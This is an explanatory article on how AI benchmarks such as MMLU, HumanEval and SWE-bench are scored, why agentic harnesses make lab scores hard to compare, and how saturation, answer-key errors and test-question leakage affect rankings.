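# Benchmark saturation and agentic evaluations: why AI labs' scores are hard to compare

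## How a benchmark turns a model's output into a score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, publish benchmark scores when they release a new model, and researchers, customers and regulators use the scores to judge which model is strongest. For several years, much of this comparison relied on two benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The strongest models now score too close to the top of both for the results to distinguish them. Labs have moved to tasks in which a model works as an agent, running commands and editing files over many steps. Scores on these tasks also depend on many things besides the model.

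### A multiple-choice question

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, built it from questions students collected by hand, many from practice exams. One high-school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The correct answer is B. Subtracting 25 from 100 gives A, which is one too few because the list includes both 25 and 100.

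The evaluator's software builds a prompt from a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, up to five solved examples, the new question, and the word "Answer:". The model then produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's answer and checks it against the key. The score is the share of right answers over the test set, and random guessing gets about 25%. The test set had 14,079 questions in the original paper and has 14,042 in the version that *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analyses.

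The evaluator must still choose a scoring rule. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses a different rule for the same exam, requiring the option the model outputs to match the answer key exactly. If the correct answer is B, a model that ranks B above the other three letters but would begin its reply with another word is right under the first rule and wrong under the second. Such details can change a score considerably. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, which differed because of the evaluation software.

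That example is old, and current models seem less sensitive. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* compares four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. Each used a different prompt, and their default temperatures (the setting for randomness in the output) ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI, a research group that tests models independently, varied the prompt and temperature for one recent model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance on 198 questions.

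### A function to complete

HumanEval is a set of 164 Python programming exercises. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote them by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), so that the solutions would not already be in the public code that models train on. Each exercise gives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. An easy one, `incr_list`, must add 1 to every number in a list, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4], which takes only one line of code. A harder one must add up the odd numbers in even positions. Codex, the model that the paper introduced, got the easy exercise right in about nine out of ten attempts and the harder one in about one out of six.

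The grader is a set of unit tests, short pieces of code that call the function with known inputs and check what it returns. Each exercise has 7.7 tests on average, and a program must pass all of them. An answer key would not work because many different programs do the same job, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than right ones did. The evaluator has to supply a sandbox, an isolated environment where unknown code can do no damage, and a rule for cutting the model off, since Codex would otherwise keep writing more functions. The evaluator also chooses how many attempts the model gets. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does.

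MMLU and HumanEval are static benchmarks. The model gets a prompt and returns an answer, and there is no environment for it to act in.

### A bug to fix

In an agentic benchmark, the model uses tools over many steps in an environment, and the grader checks the outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent's last message may say the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

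The best-known agentic benchmark for programming is SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 proposed code changes to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They kept the changes that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks. The average issue report has 195 words, and the average repository, which holds all of a project's code, has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests. The average gold patch, the human-written reference solution, edits about 33 lines.

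Labs have mostly reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set of 500 tasks that software developers kept after screening. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), the screeners expected an experienced engineer to need less than an hour for about 90% of these tasks.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) shows an example task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The agent gets this report and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not get the fix itself, called the gold patch, or the tests, one of which calls `kernS` on the same expression and checks the result.

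The harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, sits between the report and the tests. It supplies the prompts and the tool interface, records what has happened, handles retries and determines when to stop the run. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early harness in enough detail to follow a run through it. The models of 2024 are long out of date, but harnesses still use the same basic loop.

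The run begins with a prompt, which varies between evaluators. SWE-agent's prompt contains the issue report, instructions, documentation for the available commands and, optionally, a demonstration. The prompt in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also includes a limit on how many tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) the model may use, and an instruction not to modify the tests, because a sound rewrite of the code could otherwise fail the project's own tests.

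The model replies with a short piece of reasoning and a command. For the `kernS` bug, it would likely start by searching for the function's name or writing a small script that reproduces the crash. The successful SWE-agent runs with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo all started in one of those two ways. Whoever sets up the harness decides which commands are available. SWE-agent has special commands for searching, viewing and editing files, whereas mini-SWE-agent, the minimal harness on the SWE-bench leaderboard, offers only bash, the ordinary command line.

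The harness then executes the command and sends back the output, though not always all of it. SWE-agent's file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time. If a search finds more than 50 matches, SWE-agent returns a suggestion to narrow the query instead of the matches. It discards an edit that contains a syntax error and prompts the model to try again. The configuration of the machine can also decide the result. Anthropic reports that a brief spike in memory use can kill a container, the isolated environment in which the agent works, in a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

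The harness then adds the command and its output to the record and passes the record back to the model, which produces another command. After the first few turns, most SWE-agent runs settle into editing a file, running the code and editing again. The record keeps growing, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo). To save space, SWE-agent shortens every output except the last five to a single line. Other harnesses use compaction, which replaces the older parts of the conversation with a summary. In both cases, the harness's designer decides what information the model still has at step 30.

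A run ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit. Yang and colleagues set a limit of $4 per task, after which the harness submitted whatever edits the model had made. Successful runs with GPT-4 Turbo took a median of 12 steps and $1.21, while failed runs averaged 21 steps and $2.52.

To grade the attempt, the software applies the model's changes to the repository and runs two groups of tests: those that failed before the human fix and should now pass, and those that passed before and should still pass. If any test in either group fails, the task counts as unsolved. Some of the tests are faulty and reject correct fixes. Jimenez and colleagues describe a near miss on Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. Formatting went wrong when a certain setting was on. The model edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. A test with the setting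 off caught the mistake, so the attempt counted as unsolved.

That Sphinx attempt was made without an agent. In the 2023 experiments, the model got the issue and a selection of files in one long prompt, and its single reply was the patch. Agents later faced the same tasks and tests. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of SWE-bench in this static format and 12.47% inside SWE-agent. Whether SWE-bench is an agentic benchmark therefore depends on how the evaluator runs it.

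### The components of a score

A published score depends on the model, harness, tools, machine, compute budget, task set and grader. Static benchmarks have most of these too, but in such simple forms that readers could usually ignore them.

| Component | MMLU | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the model under test | the model under test |
| Harness | none, only a prompt template | prompts, command formats, handling of the record, retries, stopping rules |
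| Tools and machine | none | command line or custom tools, container, memory limits |
| Compute budget | one reply per question | steps, tokens or dollars per task; number of attempts |
| Task set | 57 subjects, 14,042 questions | 2,294 tasks, or a subset |
| Grader | answer key and a rule for reading off the answer | tests that the agent does not get |

Even the task set can vary. The SWE-bench site lists the original 2,294 tasks, the 500 of Verified, a cheaper "Lite" set of 300, and separate multilingual and multimodal sets. Evaluators also drop tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could mean anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full 500, depending on how the model would have done on the missing 23.

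Anthropic's guide states that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, and Vals AI, an independent tester, makes the same point about SWE-bench. Yet the tables in which scores circulate usually list only the model and its score. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited about 102,000 published results, covering 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun, such as the temperature or the maximum length of a reply. Every agentic result lacked the plan of the run and its limits. The audit drew on leaderboard copies and automatic converters, so some of the missing settings may well exist in documents that never reached the database, but a reader who has only the table can't see them.

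### Who publishes scores, and for what

Three kinds of publisher release most public scores. Labs report results for their own models, mainly in launch tables, the score tables that accompany a release. They also use benchmarks internally. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, on Google's developer blog, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) write that engineers who build harnesses often run agentic benchmarks, see the total score change by a few points and have no idea why.

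Benchmark maintainers run leaderboards. The one for SWE-bench Verified accepts almost any system, from a simple loop to systems that generate several solutions and review them. Its "Bash Only" view runs every model in the same system, mini-SWE-agent, to compare the models themselves. The maintainers tested the then-current models this way in February 2026. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed the results because the labs had not reported them themselves.

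Independent testers such as Epoch AI and Vals AI run models from many labs, and their scores sometimes differ from the labs' own. For a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, the reported score on GPQA-Diamond was 65%, while Epoch AI measured 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often do not report their prompt and temperature. It has since found developers' scores on that benchmark in line with independent runs. Such checks are rare. In the audit by Reuel and colleagues, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. In about half of the 181 cases where different organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold.

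Benchmark scores inform decisions about safety as well as purchases. Reuel and colleagues list deployment decisions and regulatory assessments among their uses. In 2024 OpenAI made SWE-bench one of several tests for the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in its Preparedness Framework, its system for tracking dangerous capabilities. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that models had seen some of the answers in training and that many of the tasks they still failed had faulty tests.

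These uses call for different set-ups. Someone who wants to rank models will run them all in the same simple harness, which Epoch AI considers usually enough. Someone who wants to know how capable or dangerous a model could be needs the best harness available. OpenAI argued in 2024 that a risk assessment should also allow for improvements that outsiders may build later. Two evaluators can therefore run the same model on the same tasks, make no mistakes, and publish different scores.

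## What it means for a benchmark to be saturated

In casual use, a benchmark is saturated when its top scores are high. The stricter definition in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires the best models' scores to be so close together that chance could explain the differences, and to be near the ceiling, the highest score that looks attainable. The ceiling can be below 100%, for instance because some answers in the key are wrong.

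The definition only concerns the best models of the day, so a saturated benchmark can still show that a model scoring 60% is weaker than one scoring 92%. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), Indian models have their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, while the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 don't report scores on either. A missing score doesn't prove that a benchmark is saturated, since a lab may also drop it to save money or because the result doesn't suit its marketing.

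### Stagnation, human-level scores and mastery

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated when the best models have similar scores well below the ceiling. The models may share a weakness that a later model overcomes. In conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Scores clustered until a breakthrough in model design raised them.

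It is often hard to tell stagnation from saturation because nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, compared top scores across several types of benchmark. On every mathematics benchmark where the leading models had bunched together, the top score was nearly perfect. The leaders had also bunched together on most writing benchmarks, but well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests that a writing prompt leaves out some of what makes an answer good, such as the reader's taste, so no model could get full marks. If so, those benchmarks are saturated at a low ceiling, but the scores are also consistent with stagnation, in which case a better writer could still raise them.

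Some researchers consider a benchmark saturated once models match human performance. Akhtar and colleagues avoid this definition because human scores are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because a benchmark can still separate models that have passed the human score. For example, if experts score 70% on a large test and the five best models score between 75% and 90%, the test still ranks those models even though all five outperform the experts.

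Models can saturate a benchmark without mastering the skill it tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that researchers retire benchmarks once scores are high, assuming that the remaining errors come from faulty labels. Faulty labels did explain more than half of the models' failures on most of the benchmarks the paper examined. But the rest included real mistakes, and the best models consistently failed some kinds of question. A 3% error rate on grade-school arithmetic matters to anyone relying on the answers, even if every leading model shares it.

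### The standard error of a score

A benchmark score is an estimate. Another set of equally good questions would have given a slightly different number, and so would a second run, because models don't answer the same way every time. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of this variation. For a test where each answer is either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

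SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score is a 95% confidence interval: a range calculated this way contains the model's true average about 95% of the time. A score of 90% on the 164 exercises of HumanEval has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the interval runs from about 85% to 95%. On MMLU's 14,042 questions the standard error is only 0.25 points, and the interval runs from 89.5% to 90.5%.

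Both scores in a comparison are uncertain, so the gap between them has a larger standard error than either score alone:

SE of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Two models near 90% must differ by about 6.5 points on HumanEval before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On MMLU, 0.7 points is enough.

This formula ignores that the models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Comparing them question by question therefore removes some of the noise, and averaging over repeated runs removes more. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the smallest gap HumanEval can detect between models that get about half the exercises right. It is 11 points with the ordinary formula, 8 when comparing question by question, and between 2 and 4 when also averaging over repeated runs.

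Whether the top models are statistically alike therefore depends partly on how they are measured. A benchmark that looks saturated after one run per model may still separate the same models after twenty runs each. The sharper comparison requires each model's result on each question, so readers can't make it from total scores alone.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on a leaderboard into a number between 0 and 1, using only the models' total scores. If the best model scores 92% on MMLU and the fifth scores 90%, for example, the gap is two percentage points.

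1. Replace the number of questions with a smaller "effective" number, n^0.5, which is the square root of n. For 14,042 questions this is 118.5.
2. Calculate the standard error of the gap with that smaller number: √(0.92 × 0.08 / 118.5 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 118.5) = 0.037, or 3.7 points.
3. Divide the gap by its standard error to get R: 2 / 3.7 = 0.54.
4. Calculate the index, S = exp(−R²): exp(−0.29) = 0.75.

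If the first and fifth models have the same score, S is 1. As the gap grows relative to its standard error, S falls toward 0. Akhtar and colleagues sort the values into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above). In this example, MMLU has high saturation.

With all 14,042 questions in the formula, the standard error of the gap falls from 3.7 points to 0.34, R rises to 5.9, and S is practically 0. This one choice in the first step moves the benchmark from high saturation to the bottom of the scale, even though the scores haven't changed.

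Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to keep the size of the test set from dominating the index. There are also statistical reasons to think that the full n overstates precision. First, questions often come in related groups. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get several wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP tripled. Second, some errors don't shrink as the test grows. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied benchmarks graded by another AI model, where the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions affect the scores. Ordinary 95% intervals ignore this variation, and Messing found that they contained the true value less often as the number of examples grew.

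Taking the square root of the number of questions discounts them much more than Miller's figures support. DROP has 9,622 questions, and a tripled standard error makes them equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones, while the square root would make them equivalent to 98. Errors from the grader or the set-up create a minimum uncertainty regardless of the number of questions, so it is better to represent them by adding a fixed amount to the standard error.

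The paper's worked examples show how much this matters on real leaderboards. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation using the full number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S with √n | S with full n | R with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 | 2.9 |
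| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 | 8.7 |

By the usual standard, a gap is not statistically significant if R is below 1.96. With the full n, the gaps between the leaders are still not significant on MATH-500 and LiveBench, but they are significant on the other three benchmarks. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, goes from high saturation to a clear difference between first and fifth place.

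MATH-500 shows a separate problem with the bins. With the full n, its index is 0.14, which counts as low saturation, although a gap of 1.4 standard errors could easily be chance. Saturation counts as high only when the gap is smaller than 0.6 standard errors, and even equally good models would rarely be that close. If five models had exactly the same skill and independent errors, the average gap between first and fifth would still be about 1.6 standard errors. That gives an S of 0.07, so the index would typically put them in the low bin. The square root partly hides this problem by inflating the standard errors, so fixing the index would require changing the bins as well as using the full n.

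The five benchmarks in the table rank in the same order with √n as with the full n, but each moves to a different bin. The index is therefore reasonable evidence that one benchmark is more saturated than another of similar size, but weak evidence that any particular benchmark is saturated.

The index also leaves half of the definition untested, because Akhtar and colleagues take the best observed score as the ceiling, which always puts the top model at the ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 with a top score of about 79%, and they describe it as probably stagnated. To judge whether a benchmark is saturated, a reader needs the top score and some idea of the ceiling as well as the index.

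### The 60-benchmark study

Akhtar and colleagues used the index to find out how common saturation is and which kinds of benchmark are less prone to it. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only ones that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and a usable leaderboard, then added others, such as multilingual benchmarks, to fill gaps. For each of the final 60, they recorded properties such as age, size, languages and answer format.

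Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high bin. The count of 29 would be lower if the formula used the full number of questions instead of its square root. MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, for example, would drop out. The count also depends on which models were on the leaderboards at the time, because new models can close the gap on a benchmark that looked unsaturated or create a gap on one that had stagnated.

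In a regression that included the recorded properties together, age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Benchmarks tended to be more saturated if they were older or had smaller test sets. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers keep optimizing their models against the same questions until the scores converge, but acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause.

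Age alone is only weakly associated with saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The figure for newer benchmarks is perhaps more useful for choosing a test, because it shows that many reach high saturation within two years of release.

The effect of size is partly built into the index. For the same scores, a larger test set gives a smaller standard error and a lower S, even with the square root. Some of the association would therefore appear even if large and small benchmarks had the same gaps between models. Extra questions help separate models, but the regression can't show that large benchmarks have any further advantage.

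Several features that might protect a benchmark from saturation made little difference. The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than the 28 with multiple choice or other closed formats. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which could explain the difference. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but the crowdsourced group was older overall, so the advantage is uncertain.

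Private test sets, whose questions the maintainers keep secret, showed no protective effect against saturation either. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark designers not to rely on secrecy alone, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private. At the overall rate, about two of those four would be saturated. If secrecy halved the risk, about one would be, and a difference of one benchmark is far too small to detect. The study measured how close the top scores were, not whether secrecy keeps answers out of training data.

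## Why MMLU and HumanEval stopped separating the best models

Both tests were very hard for the models of their day. When Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU in September 2020, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the three smaller versions did no better than guessing. UnifiedQA, a smaller model with extra training on other question-answering datasets, had the best result in the paper at 48.9%. Crowd workers with no special expertise scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, based on the 95th percentile of real exam-takers where they had that figure and an educated guess where they didn't.

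HumanEval followed in July 2021. GPT-3 solved none of the exercises, and Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt at each. Chen and colleagues raised this to 37.7% by training Codex further on correct standalone functions.

| Date | Model | MMLU | HumanEval, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3 (largest) | 43.9% | – |
| July 2021 | Codex | – | 28.8% |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 70.0% | 48.1% |
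| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | 67.0% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, outside test | – | 88.4% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 88.0% | – |

The March 2023 scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which listed MMLU first in its benchmark table. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports the 88.4%, which is 21 points above OpenAI's own figure for GPT-4. OpenAI had tested the base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, while Liu and colleagues tested the commercial version, which probably explains much of the gap. The GPT-4o score comes from *MMLU-CF* (2024), which introduced a replacement for MMLU.

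According to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), MMLU was the dominant general benchmark through 2023 but lost its value once the leading models consistently scored above 90%. The 40-row launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) included neither MMLU nor HumanEval.

Most of the rise in scores reflects better models, but flaws in the benchmarks made the top models harder to tell apart. MMLU's answer key contains many errors. HumanEval is small, and its tests miss bugs. Both benchmarks have also been public for years, so models may have learned some of the answers in training.

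### Errors in MMLU's answer key

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. More than 9% of these questions had an error. Adjusting for the number of questions in each subject, they estimated an error rate of 6.49% for the whole exam, or about 910 of its 14,042 questions.

Some of the errors came from the software that extracted the questions. In College Chemistry, it sometimes split a question that ran over several lines, so that part of the question became option A and the real option D disappeared. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16" without including it. In a formal logic question, the answer key marks one formula as correct and an equivalent formula as wrong. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions. The answer key was wrong for about a third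 of the 100.

These errors lower the highest score an honest test-taker could expect. Someone who answered every sound question correctly, but never matched the key on a flawed one, would get 93.5%. Matching the key on a quarter of the flawed questions, as a random guesser would on average, raises this to 95.1%. The true ceiling may be slightly higher, because the intended answer to a badly worded question is often easy to guess. A model at 90% therefore had roughly five points left to gain, rather than the ten that its score implied.

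The errors also make small gaps between models hard to interpret. A one-point gap on MMLU is unlikely to be chance, because the test is so large. But one point is only 140 questions, so the gap could come entirely from the 910 or so flawed ones. On those questions, a higher score may just mean more agreement with a faulty answer key.

Gema and colleagues also found that removing the flawed questions changed the rankings. In Virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th place to a tie for first. But only 43 Virology questions remained, and all ten models compared got between 37 and 40 of them right, so the new ranking could easily be chance too.

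Many benchmarks have errors, as MMLU does. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, including wrong answers and contamination, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Those 40 were more saturated than the rest, but they were also about 21 months older on average, so it is unclear whether the quality problems contributed to the saturation.

### HumanEval's weak tests and small size

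HumanEval has the opposite problem, because its grader accepts wrong answers. In one exercise, the model must write a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a data type that doesn't preserve order. The program still passed all the original tests.

Liu and colleagues built a stricter version of HumanEval, called HumanEval+. They asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per exercise, then used a program to generate about 1,000 more by making small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. This increased the average number of tests per exercise from fewer than 10 to 764. To grade an answer, they ran it and a corrected reference solution on the same inputs and compared the outputs.

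On the stricter tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, because 20 of the 145 programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. ChatGPT fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests now beat it, but only by two and six exercises, which is too few to establish a ranking. The evidence that the original tests missed errors is much stronger, because the stricter tests found specific bugs in programs that had passed.

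Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the 164 reference solutions. One, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejects December 31, 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. None of the original tests exposed this defect, so it didn't lower any model's score.

Even with perfect tests, HumanEval's 164 exercises are too few to compare models near the top. At a score of 95%, the standard error is 1.7 points, so two models must differ by about 4.7 points for the gap to be statistically significant. That is about eight exercises, roughly as many as a model at 95% fails in total. HumanEval+ lowers scores, which leaves room for improvement for a while, but it has the same 164 exercises.

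### Leaked questions and retests

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that models do well on benchmarks because their training data contain many of the test questions. Some exposure is almost certain, because models train on huge amounts of web text and the students who compiled MMLU took its questions from free online sources. The paper also cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting this contamination is consistently reliable, so evaluators can rarely rule it out for a given score.

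There is direct evidence that current models have seen some benchmark questions before. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill it in, which should be difficult for a model that hasn't seen the question. All three guessed the hidden option much more often on older benchmarks than on newly generated questions. The older benchmarks included part of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. More predictable wrong options in the older questions could explain part of the difference.

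Gema and colleagues also found that in MMLU's Professional Law and Formal Logic sections, some models agreed with the answer key at least as often on flawed questions as on sound ones, which suggests they had memorized the key. Formal Logic is better evidence of this because many of its errors are wrong answers in the key. In Professional Law, many questions don't specify a jurisdiction, and a model that assumes US law will usually match the key without having memorized it.

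To measure how many points exposure adds, researchers can write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of arithmetic word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human annotators wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, with a similar number of steps and similar answers.

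Several checks suggest that the new problems matched the old ones well. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8k's release, or whose training data does, also scored about the same on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The drops were most consistent in Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to drop more, as one would expect if they had memorized part of it. But the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, did about as well on the new problems as on the old. This was true of GPT-4 even though OpenAI had included some of GSM8k's training problems, which are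 separate from the test problems, in its training data.

The leading models probably did as well on the new problems because they are good enough at arithmetic to solve them whether or not they have seen the old ones. Their labs may also have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, but Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mistral Large, the company's strongest model, was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and it would be odd for Mistral to clean the data for that model alone. Even the models with large drops could reason to some extent. Phi-2 lost 6% and still solved more than half of GSM1k.

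The retests of MMLU and HumanEval show much larger drops, but they are harder to interpret. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on *MMLU-CF*, almost 15 points below its MMLU score. In *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (2024), models scored 39.4% lower on average on problems adapted from HumanEval. Both sets of new questions were harder by design, so even a model that had never seen the originals would have scored lower. GSM1k measures the effect of leakage better because its questions match GSM8K's in difficulty.

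More recent results also suggest that leakage adds little to the scores of the strongest models. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced the names and categories in a set of logic puzzles. Falcon3 10B, a small model, did significantly worse on the new version, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, given an ordinary prompt, rose from 89.7% to 99.3%.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI funded it and has many of the solutions, but Epoch AI withholds the rest, so a model's scores on the two groups can be compared. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, in the three easier tiers GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the withheld ones. In Tier 4, the hardest, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with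 only 53 withheld problems in the easier tiers and 20 in Tier 4, this comparison could miss a moderate effect.

Leakage probably inflates some scores, especially those of weaker models, and may change the order of models that are only a few points apart. But it is a poor explanation for the top models' high scores. Even the largest drop on GSM1k is small compared with the 44-point gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4o on MMLU.

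### How long the harder static benchmarks lasted

As the best models' scores on MMLU and HumanEval approached the maximum, researchers wrote harder static benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has more questions that require reasoning than MMLU does, and its scores depend less on the wording of the prompt. GPQA, the source of GPQA-Diamond, consists of expert-level science questions. Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that every model its organizers tried had failed.

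Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, now lists all three as legacy evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The scores below are from OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra.

| Benchmark | Introduced | Scores in September 2026 | Status at Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 2023 | 92.6–96.0% (six models) | legacy |
| MMLU-Pro | 2024 | not in the table | legacy |
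| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 57.2–65.0% with tools (four models) | legacy, but a subset is in use |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 73.2–97.6% (five models) | not listed |

GPQA-Diamond stopped separating the best models less than three years after its release. The six scores in the table span 3.4 points, which is about 1.5 standard errors of the difference between two models' scores on its 198 questions. The highest and lowest scores of six equally good models would typically differ by at least that much. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, are still far from 100%. Artificial Analysis has replaced the full set with a selection of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

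FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated the fastest. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In July 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o4-mini had the top score, 6.3%, and that most leading models scored zero. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% that October, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems (97.6%).

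The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the number of tokens each model could use increased tenfold in November 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that in June 2026 the maintainers corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7. Across all tiers, 42% of the problems had errors. All scores rose after the correction, according to Digital Applied (2026).

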